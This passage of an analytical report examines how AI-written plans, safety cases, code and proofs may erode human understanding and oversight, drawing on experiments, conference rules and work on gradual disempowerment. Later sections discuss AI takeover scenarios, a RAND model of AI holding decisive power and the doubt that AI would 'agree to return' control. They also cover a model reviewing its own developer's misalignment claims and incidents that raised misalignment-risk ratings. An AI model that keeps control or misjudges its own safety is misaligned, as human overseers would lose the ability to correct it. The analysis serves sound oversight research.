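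The reply also assumes that people know when to ask and what to ask. Group B had the answers in its documentation but didn't realise that its proposals raised a question. Shen and Tamkin's participants could ask the assistant for as many explanations as they liked, and 21 of the 25 in the analysed recordings asked for at least one, but the AI group still scored lower.

Vague questions may not help much either. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, six students asked the agent to explain the code, with prompts such as "First, explain the whole project". They averaged 64 per cent on the comprehension questions, about the same as students who pasted in the task description. Students who told the agent which pieces of code to use averaged 74 per cent. To write such a prompt, they already had to know roughly how the program should work. (Again, the numbers are small, and some students used several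 kinds of prompt.)

A model could solve part of this problem by checking every proposed change and objecting without waiting for the right question, as group A did. Bun's AI reviewers worked a bit like this. A team that set up such reviews and read the objections might do better than group B, and its members would learn some of the theory in the process. Storey would leave more of the work to people. In her tool Cognitive Tours, AI suggests which parts of a program need explaining and flags outdated explanations, but people decide what matters and write the explanations.

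Reviews of this kind only help when somebody proposes a change to the software. Suppose the shop's sales manager signs a contract with a group of schools that pay their bills after 30 days. Nobody consults the model because no code is being changed, and the software cancels the schools' first order after three days because it is unpaid. A colleague who knew the rule might have mentioned it when the manager described the deal over lunch. The shop could also have the model check its contracts, but somebody would have to think of that first, most likely someone who already knew how the software treats late payers.

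## When the loss is real and how deliberation can be kept

The colleague who could have warned the sales manager over lunch had picked up the three-day rule by working on the software. People can gain this kind of knowledge from any of the six processes without anyone setting out to teach it. The processes differ in who learns, how good the evidence is, and how long an organisation could go without noticing a loss. Even before AI, people in some of these processes produced the document without learning much.

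| Process | What people could learn | Who could learn it | Has anyone measured it? | Hollow before AI? | When a loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company plans | Other units' constraints, reasons for priorities | Managers | Partly: agreement on priorities in 164 plants, without AI | Often | At the next event the plan doesn't cover |
| Safety cases | How the system can fail and what prevents it | Engineers, operators, mechanics | No | Sometimes, as with the Nimrod | In a rare fault or accident, perhaps decades later |
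| Federal rules and environmental reviews | The evidence, the alternatives, the likely effects | Agency staff | No | Sometimes, when lawyers or contractors supplied the reasons | In court, or when experienced reviewers run short |
| Public consultations | Unexpected facts and objections; how to argue a case | Officials; the public | No | Often | When a policy meets a case officials never read about |
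| Military plans | The commander's intent, each other's limits | Staff officers, subordinate commanders | No, only speed and quality | Sometimes | Within hours or days |
| Software | Why the program works as it does | Programmers | Yes, in small experiments | Sometimes, after the original team left | At the next difficult change or bug |

Only the software researchers have compared what people know after doing the work with and without AI. The losses they found were real but mostly moderate. Software is the easiest case to study because researchers can usually tell within an hour whether a programmer has found the bug. No one has measured the loss for safety cases, where it could kill people.

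How much a loss matters depends partly on how quickly people need the knowledge. A company that loses its main supplier usually has a few days to respond, so its managers have time to ask a model what the plan implies. A battalion commander whose bridge has just collapsed may have ten minutes and no network connection. The case for making people do the work themselves is therefore stronger for brigade staffs and reactor operators than for most companies, even though the evidence about learning is equally thin for both.

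### How much was there to lose?

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because other people expect them to, whether or not the procedures help with the work. A strategic plan, for example, makes a company look well run to its bank and auditors. Following the plan closely might get in the way of running the company, so managers keep the plan separate from daily work and avoid checking whether they match. Meyer and Rowan also used the word "decoupling", but for this gap between official procedures and daily work, which existed long before machines could write plans.

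If planning is just a ceremony, as the executive who compared it to a tribal ritual suggested, almost nothing is lost by having a model write the plan. The twenty managers get their six weeks back, and the bank still gets its plan.

Meyer and Rowan's argument doesn't establish what share of paperwork is ceremony, though. People can also learn something by accident from a ceremony. Managers at a pointless planning meeting, for example, may hear from the person next to them that the warehouse is full.

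Sceptics can also argue that groups deliberate badly even when they are trying. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the members of a group together know enough to pick the best option, but each member's information favours a worse one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version in which three people choose between two applicants. Applicant A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. But all three people know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths, while each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Each person therefore counts two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B, so B wins unanimously if they vote without discussion.

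Talking often doesn't fix this, because people tend to mention and repeat what everyone already knows. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues pooled 65 such studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Even with financial incentives and shared preferences, the groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* chose the inferior option most of the time.

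In two recent experiments, unaided groups chose the best of three options about as often as they would have by picking at random. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Without help, 31 per cent of the groups picked the best city. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose between three candidates for a university job, and 32.6 per cent of the unaided groups agreed unanimously on the right one.

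A language model that received everyone's information could add up the points and would almost always get both tasks right. When all the relevant facts are already in writing, letting a model combine them is probably better than holding a meeting.

These experiments are a less reliable guide to organisations, where much of what people know is not in writing. The logistics officer may not think to mention that half her trucks are under repair until somebody proposes the upstream track. The groups in both recent experiments were also strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes. Managers who have worked together for ten years know whom to ask, though they may also avoid contradicting certain colleagues. The researchers scored the group's decision, so the results are weak evidence of what members understood afterwards.

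Hidden profiles are also a reason to improve deliberation. A war game forces the logistics officer to say how long the fuel will last, which an open discussion doesn't. The sceptics are right that putting people in a room and asking for a document doesn't reliably make them pool what they know. Whether a well-designed process does is a separate question, and the answer could be worth a lot of money.

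### A break-even calculation

Suppose each of the twenty managers spends 27 hours on the annual plan, or 540 hours in total. At $100 an hour, a model that writes an equally good plan saves the company $54,000. Suppose also that the company faces one shock a year that the plan doesn't cover, such as a supplier going bankrupt, and that it loses $1 million if its units respond in incompatible ways. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

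The old process pays for itself if it raises the chance of a coordinated response by more than

$$\frac{\text{value of the hours saved}}{\text{shocks per year} \times \text{cost of an uncoordinated response}} = \frac{\$54{,}000}{1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000} = 5.4\%$$

that is, by 5.4 percentage points. If managers who receive the plan from a model coordinate well 70 per cent of the time, managers who wrote it together would have to do so more than 75.4 per cent of the time. That seems achievable if the planning is any good.

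If an uncoordinated response costs only $300,000, the threshold rises to 18 points, and the managers would have to coordinate successfully more than 88 per cent of the time. Few planning processes are likely to be that good. The threshold is similar, at 16.2 points, for a company that loses $1 million from an uncoordinated response but has a shock only once every three years.

The saving is much easier to see than the loss. The finance director can find the $54,000 in the first year's timesheets. Suppose the old process had raised the chance of a coordinated response from 60 to 70 per cent. Those ten points would be worth $100,000 a year, nearly twice what the process costs. But without it the company would have about four uncoordinated responses in ten years instead of three, and each would have some other plausible explanation, such as a new sales director. To have an 80 per cent chance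 of telling the difference from luck by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to observe about 350 shocks under each kind of planning, which would take about 350 years for each at one shock a year.

A cheaper option is to let the model write the plan and then have the managers argue about it for three hours each. This would cost $6,000, so it would need to improve the chance of a coordinated response by only 0.6 points if a failure costs $1 million, or 2 points if it costs $300,000. To justify its extra cost, the full process would have to improve that chance by a further 4.8 or 16 points, respectively. In many companies, the three hours of argument would probably be the better choice.

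The calculation leaves out other things the old process might provide, such as training for junior managers or evidence of who knows their job. It also assumes the two plans are equally good. A company that thinks the model's plan is better should add the difference to the $54,000.

### Which remedies restore which function?

If a manager writes half a page on what her region needs, and why, before she sees the model's draft, she has to do some of the thinking that the full plan used to require. Drafting first mainly restores the formative function, but it also gives her some claim to the result. The order probably matters, because officials who started from a consultation tool's answers tended to stay close to them, and managers who read the model's plan first may do the same. Direct evidence that drafting first helps people remember is weak, since it comes mainly from the very small essay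 study described earlier.

Researchers have better evidence on models that ask questions and leave the decision to people, though the two main experiments disagree. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds to make sure everybody shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Groups with this help mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed something new in 61 per cent of the aided groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unaided groups.

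But only 23 per cent of the groups with AI help chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-helped groups didn't use the information they had found, since 63 per cent of them would have chosen correctly if they had simply counted the good and bad facts they mentioned.

Córdova and colleagues' system used GPT-5 and was more selective. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it stepped in only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't give away the answer. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Participants preferred it to write to the whole group.

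The newer model, better timing or the devil's advocate messages might explain why this system worked and the earlier one didn't. Córdova and colleagues' task may also have been easier. Their three participants started with different favourites and so had a reason to argue, while Alsobay's five all began with information that favoured the same wrong city.

Some of the improvement may also have come from members agreeing more often, rather than from better insight. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups with the shared AI still mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, up from 1.7 without help.

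An AI playing devil's advocate may cause less personal conflict than a colleague would. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Córdova and colleagues' participants rated mutual respect similarly with and without the AI, perhaps because nobody had to take its objections personally. But Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could come to depend on such a facilitator. Neither experiment removed the AI afterwards to see whether the group had learned to deliberate better. Shell's internal consultants also asked good questions, but the habits they taught didn't last.

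Having authors defend a document aloud mostly restores its value as evidence that they thought about it. The chief executive can ask the regional manager why she rejected the cheaper warehouse, and will soon find out whether she has considered the question. Employers are already putting more weight on interviews, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour mention a publication that now makes reporters pitch stories by phone. They also point out that an oral exam can show that a student understands an essay without giving her any practice in constructing and revising an argument. Still, people who expect questions have a reason to study the document, so they are likely to learn something from it.

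The remedy that most directly addresses shared understanding is to take the plan away and give the team a problem the plan doesn't cover. The test proposed earlier for company managers would also work as an exercise. Each manager says what she would do about the bankrupt supplier, and the group then discusses the answers that clash. Roediger and Karpicke found in 2006 that students who practised recalling a text remembered more of it a week later than students who reread it, so the exercise might help people remember the plan as well as expose gaps. Researchers don't seem to have tested it with plans written by AI. Armed forces are the obvious place to start because they already rehearse.

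None of these exercises produces a document whose status depends on who made it. A public consultation gives people a say only if they take part and officials consider what they wrote, no matter how well the officials could defend the summary.

An organisation can also drop the process openly. Yao distinguishes the claim that a task has become unnecessary from the stronger claim that the practice through which people learned something no longer matters. If yearly planning only ever served to produce a document, and nobody uses that document, the company can stop producing it.

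AI may make dropping the plan less tempting, because producing a plan nobody reads is easier to tolerate when it takes an afternoon instead of six weeks. The company might even add a quarterly update that also goes unread. Dropping the plan would at least stop the board from assuming that somebody had thought it through, but the law or a lender may require some organisations to keep one.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

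Mathematics is a particularly clear example because a computer can check a proof line by line. After that check, there is little reason to object that the proof may be wrong, but people can still object that nobody understands it.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao argues that mathematicians used to pursue several goals at once without having to choose between them. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also invented a technique, trained students in it and helped a community form around it, so solved problems were a convenient proxy for the other goals. AI weakens that connection, and Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

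Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly revises it to try to capture what mathematicians actually want. Tao first adds verification, because many purported solutions are wrong. Verification isn't enough either, so Tao adds clear explanation, then acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally a place in the textbooks. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. AI could speed up the early stages so much that finished proofs pile up at the later ones.

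Better writing might not remove the pile. When a person writes a proof, readers can often find the difficult parts by noticing an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step. Tao worries that polishing by AI could remove such clues and leave a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This is one very good mathematician's memory, and Tao accepts that AI explanations will probably improve a lot.

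In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The signatories say they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, which almost exactly matches this report's definition of the formative function. They also complain that AI companies rush out solutions without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work.

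Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. A community of mathematicians could interpret an AI's proof in the same way.

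The comparison is a good one, but the people who wrote the classification presumably understood the parts they wrote, so the village already had some experts when it began. With an AI proof, it may have to start with none. The villagers could still come to understand the proof, especially if a model answers their questions, but somebody has to want to spend several years on a problem that already has a solution.

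Mathematicians also disagree about which parts of their work teach them something. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants were glad to hand the tedious parts of writing proofs to AI, while others thought those parts might contain something essential to the craft. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) is more optimistic and urges mathematicians to "own" AI and use it to do the kind of mathematics they already love, but better.

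### What the conferences did

Theoretical computer scientists had to turn this argument into rules quickly. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The organisers limited each author to five papers, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 papers.

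The STOC organisers worried most that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them or the field. A speaker who can't answer basic questions about the paper is little use at a meeting. STOC therefore requires authors to put their names on public submissions and to send a video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The organisers call the rules experiments.

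Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and provide "evidence of the authors' understanding". At least one author must appear in it and give the talk, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos last about 694 hours, so if the 99 committee members divided them up, each would watch about seven hours. That is a modest amount of work, and a talk is much harder to fake than a well-written paper.

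Tao suggests a similar rule, that authors who can't show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on their result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

### Do institutions repair the evidence and forget the learning?

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to repair the evidentiary function and neglect learning, partly because the people who judge documents often have the power to change the rules. They also expect some institutions to abandon the process. A journal that can no longer tell who did the thinking may decide that this doesn't matter as long as the paper is good.

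STOC fits the prediction well. Its organisers list two purposes for a conference, selecting top papers and giving researchers a place to meet. The video serves both, but nothing in the rules helps a student learn to find a proof.

FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is still deciding what to do. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers which traditional goals should remain a priority and lists "introduction of young researchers to the field" as an option. But its specific questions concern matters such as submission limits, anonymity, the use of AI in reviewing and whether to require a video, so respondents who care about training have to propose measures themselves. The survey closes on 4 January 2027.

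FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, may be closer to giving up on the process. It banned AI-generated text for its 2026 edition, which protected the work of writing, at least in principle. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility. Authors must still report how they worked, so FAccT still treats a paper as more than its text. The organisers say they made the change to bring the rules closer to those of the ACM, the professional body for computing.

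The mathematicians' statements are evidence against the prediction. Learning is central to the Fields Medallists' declaration, and Tao wants to restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, since "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework." Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also describe a proposal to award doctorates mainly for demonstrated expertise, even if AI produced the results. Students would still learn under supervision and defend their work, but the results in the thesis would no longer have to be their own discoveries. This would keep the evidence and much of the learning, but lose part of the constitutive function.

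So far the prediction holds better for the rules than for the debate. But conferences are a weak test, because they exist to judge papers and have little reason to consider learning. Universities' rules for doctoral students would be a fairer test, and so would the way companies train junior managers once AI writes their reports.

Repairing the evidence may also protect more learning than Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect. An author who has to talk about a proof for 25 minutes must learn it first, even if she didn't find it herself. But she may never have practised choosing a problem or abandoning an approach that doesn't work, and her co-authors don't have to appear.

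### Rules for deciding what not to automate

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's AI lab, proposes a checklist of five "gates" for weighing such losses before automating. The first requires automation to offer a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. The other four score, from 0 to 1, the risks of losing unwritten knowledge, becoming less resilient, breaching regulations and losing people's trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these blocks full automation. Depending on the gate, the bank then keeps the human role, has a person supervise the AI or lets the AI assist a person who decides. A role that passes every gate still gets human supervision if its weighted average risk is 0.60 or higher.

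The score for unwritten knowledge is

$$0.4 \times (1 - \text{codifiability}) + 0.3 \times \text{irreversibility} + 0.3 \times \text{criticality}$$

where codifiability measures how easily people could write the knowledge down. Suppose, as an illustration, that a bank rates a credit officer's knowledge at 0.2 for codifiability, 0.7 for irreversibility and 0.8 for criticality. The score is 0.77, so she keeps her job. If a colleague thinks codifiability should be 0.4, the score drops to 0.69 and she passes the gate towards automation. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are expert choices, and they tested the method only on stylised roles. In three of their four examples, the decision survived increases of at least 14 per cent in the thresholds or scores they varied.

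Even if the numbers were right, the method could miss much of what matters in the six cases because it scores one role at a time. When a model writes the annual plan, all twenty managers keep their roles but lose the occasion on which sales found out that engineering had a different launch date. The method could miss that loss because the knowledge didn't belong to either role.

Yao suggests questions that fit such cases better, though without numbers. They include who can revise the goals an AI system serves, whether people can get reasons they understand and can test, and whether the system leaves occasions to practise judgement with others. A company could answer these questions about its yearly plan in an afternoon. It should also ask how soon its managers would need what planning used to teach them, and whether a short exercise could teach it as well. If they would need it within minutes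 and no exercise has worked, the managers should keep doing the planning themselves.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues consider how separate decisions add up. They calculate the share of a process's working time that a company has automated, and issue an "automation debt" warning at 80 per cent. In their example, a bank gets the warning after automating all five steps of granting a loan, each of which had seemed safe to automate by itself. If a person supervises the credit decision instead, the share falls only to 80 per cent, but they drop the warning because a regulation requires that person. This exception is too generous. The Nimrod's independent adviser was also supposed to be a safeguard, and a legally required supervisor may understand the loan no better than that adviser understood the safety case, particularly after the other four steps have run without anyone for several years.

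## Many small losses and human control of institutions in the long run

A bank that automates five steps of one loan process can keep track of all five. But in a government department, one team might use AI to summarise consultations, another to draft rules and a third to check contractors' safety reports, and probably nobody keeps track of all three. Each team may save a lot of time while losing a little understanding. Some researchers worry that such losses could add up until the people who still hold the top jobs in institutions can't tell whether those institutions are working well.

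### The argument step by step

1. A team gives AI a task because the result is cheaper, faster or better. There is plenty of evidence for this. Social Europe, a politics website, cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day.
2. The people who used to do the task come to understand it less. Small experiments with programmers support this, but nobody has measured it for plans, rules or safety cases written with AI.
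3. These people become worse at judging the AI's work. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from factories and aircraft.
4. Their checks now catch little, so delegating more looks reasonable. This is conjecture.
5. After some years, taking the work back would cost so much that nobody tries. This is also conjecture, although training people clearly takes time.

Some arithmetic makes the fourth step plausible. Suppose a model drafts a council's contracts and makes ten serious mistakes a year, each costing £50,000. A reviewer who used to write contracts catches six of them, which saves £300,000, far more than her £80,000 salary. After several years of only reviewing, she catches one. She now saves £50,000, which is less than her salary, so the finance director sensibly abolishes her post.

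The director would also be right to abolish it if the reviewer were as good as ever at catching mistakes but a new model made only one such mistake a year. Catching 60 per cent of them would then save only £30,000 a year. The reviewer's record would look much the same in both cases, because she rarely finds anything. The council could find out which case it is in by planting ten faults in draft contracts and counting how many she notices.

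The fifth step depends more on time than on money. If a drafter needs ten years to become a good reviewer, an agency that stops training drafters in 2027 and starts again in 2035 will have to wait until 2045 for the new drafters to become good reviewers. It could hire reviewers from other agencies, unless those had also stopped training drafters.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how everyone could make that choice at once. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. Accurate advice from AI gives people less reason to learn, but their learning also maintains the shared knowledge. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI agents leave them worse off, and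 there can be a tipping point. This is theory, and it doesn't show how close any real profession is to that point.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a similar chain for governments that rely on very advanced AI. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. Sahoo chose the equations to represent the feared feedback, so these numbers illustrate the conjecture but are not evidence for it.

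### What overseers forget

The third step is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in chemical plants and similar industries. Engineers automated a process because they thought the operators were unreliable, then asked the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. An operator who has only watched for years is out of practice, yet she has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and she needs more skill than usual.

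Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that people lose knowledge they don't use, and that they can develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. People were already concerned then that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The software tool Bun is in a similar position today, because the people who maintain its AI-written code knew the old program.

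Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Similarly, an official can tick a box to confirm that she has reviewed an AI draft without noticing what it says.

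Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, deciding which of them to accept is "an impossible task" for the human supervisor.

The point about fading knowledge applies better to documents than the point about attention, because someone reviewing a draft rule has days rather than seconds and can ask the model for an explanation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the automated system's mistake. That is good evidence of automation bias but weak evidence that overseers lose their skills, because the pilots still knew how to fly.

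Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Engineers could also make the computer use methods that the operator can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A council that plants faults in contracts could avoid this problem by telling the reviewer afterwards which faults it had planted.

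Her last irony is that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training people, because people hardly ever have to step in. An organisation that bought AI to save money will not welcome this expense.

### What the law asks of overseers

The World Economic Forum explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who stay alert to automation bias, and that Article 4 requires AI literacy. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Regulators have said that a human reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, so a token check isn't enough.

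This is a sensible standard, and QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod would have failed it. But the rules largely don't account for competent overseers losing their competence. A lawyer who judges AI-written contracts well at first may judge them badly after two years without drafting one. The World Economic Forum article therefore proposes that overseers should have to demonstrate that they can overrule the system, and should regularly practise without it, as pilots do. It has no data on how quickly lawyers or officials lose their skills.

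The rules also leave a lot out. For example, Article 22 wouldn't apply to an AI summary of a consultation, because the summary doesn't decide anything about an individual. Social Europe adds that the AI Act assesses systems one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of dozens of harmless-looking systems on one department.

Social Europe proposes a "dependency index", which is the gap between how well an institution's staff perform with AI and without it. Suppose officials find 18 of 20 planted faults with AI and 15 without, and two years later they find 19 with AI and 10 without. Their work with AI has improved, but the gap has grown from three faults to nine. The gap can mislead because it also grows when the AI improves and the officials' own skill stays the same, so the score without AI is the better one to track.

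### What this adds to gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces human work in many small steps. The best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to build schools, while governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in the same position as the oil-funded ones, even if no AI system tried to take power.

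They therefore argue that people would lose control mainly because institutions stop needing them. Lost understanding has a smaller part in their argument, though they mention that people may need more AI to review what AI decides, and that firms and workers will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace.

The losses in the six processes could weaken human control even where institutions still need people and want to serve them. Suppose voters keep their incomes and all their legal powers over a water company, and its directors sincerely want to serve the public. Even then, neither group might be able to tell whether a plan to run down the reservoirs is clever or reckless. Conversely, workers may understand a plant completely but have no influence because a strike no longer hurts anyone. The two problems would make each other worse, since the people who work at an institution are often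 the most likely to notice that it has stopped serving the public.

Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to be mostly a stopgap, because companies will try to get around them. Such laws could fail even if every company obeys them, because the people responsible for oversight may no longer understand what they are overseeing. But this loss of understanding may be easier to fix, since keeping a few hundred reservoir engineers in practice is a much smaller task than giving a whole economy a reason to need people.

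Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who would notice, organise and fight back. Jedlička therefore thinks the future is likely to have more reversals and conflict than these scenarios suggest. Kulveit and colleagues do say that people can still intervene, and they explain why coordinating might be hard. The mathematicians and computer scientists who protested and rewrote conference rules within months are a good example of people fighting back. But the computer scientists could see 1,665 submissions, whereas staff and the public have much less to protest about when a department's output keeps improving.

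### RAND's attempt to measure who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such losses measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members want the same thing. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power, so the committee's minimal coalitions are its ten possible trios. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

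As an illustration, the committee could give some of its seats to AI systems:

| Members | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three people can make a decision by themselves, and there are ten such trios. Replacing one person with an AI removes six of them, and replacing a second removes three more. People therefore lose nine of the ten trios while they still have a majority.

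AI can also reduce people's power without taking a seat. People may lose their seats because the committee shrinks, or AI may choose which options the committee sees, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. In that case, all ten trios would still consist of people, but an option that the AI left out couldn't win.

Their main theoretical result is that the process has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody outside it can get anything decided without it. This alone doesn't mean that AI is in charge, because that also depends on who belongs to the coalition. A jury that must be unanimous, for example, has only one minimal coalition, which is all twelve jurors.

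The mathematics doesn't imply that the end state is permanent either. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get control back: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from so many connected decisions would be expensive. The loss of skills is the fifth step of the argument above, and the model doesn't provide evidence for it.

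The approach assumes that researchers can list who takes part in a decision and what the options are. It also measures people's power over a decision but not whether they understand it, so five people who approve whatever a model recommends still make up all ten trios. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have and how many tasks the AI controls. But people might overrule it less often because it has improved or because they have stopped paying attention, as with the contract reviewer.

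In the RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux say organisations should regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. This is the report's most useful advice, and it doesn't depend on the mathematics. For example, an agency could have its staff write one rule a year without AI, and record how many weeks it took and how many people knew how to do it. An increase from 20 weeks to 35 over a few years would be a warning while some of the agency's experts are still there.

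### Who understands the AI developers' own documents?

AI developers are a good test case because they have to judge whether AI is safe, and models already write much of their code and do a growing share of their research. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reports that leading labs made two disclosures about this automation in one week of September 2026.

People still matter a great deal at Anthropic. The company's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Internal measures didn't show that AI had doubled the pace of development for any sustained period.

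AI developers write a lot about risk. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those for aircraft and reactors, an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment when the public uses them.

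Neither company appears to say how much of these documents its models draft. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This makes clear who is responsible, but people were also responsible for the Nimrod's safety case, and it was still flawed.

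Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a model reviews the company's argument about the dangers of its own models. The review may well find gaps that people missed. But two of the report's main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A model that did have these properties would be an especially unreliable reviewer of those claims. The part on misalignment alone is more than 60 pages long, so it would be useful to know how many people can follow the whole argument.

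The reports change when there is bad news. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August report disclosed this gap in the company's safeguards and downgraded a verdict from February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These revisions are a better sign than assessments that never change, but readers relied for months on a February verdict that was too favourable.

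In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI wrote these assessments and kept them private, its staff could still have learned from them, but outsiders would have no evidence that they had.

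An outside examiner could find out more in an afternoon by using the test proposed for company managers. She would ask everyone who approved a safety case which of its claims is most likely to be false, and what result would make them stop the training run. If their answers were vague or contradictory, nobody at the company would be able to use the safety case.

### If AI plans and acts well, do people need to understand?

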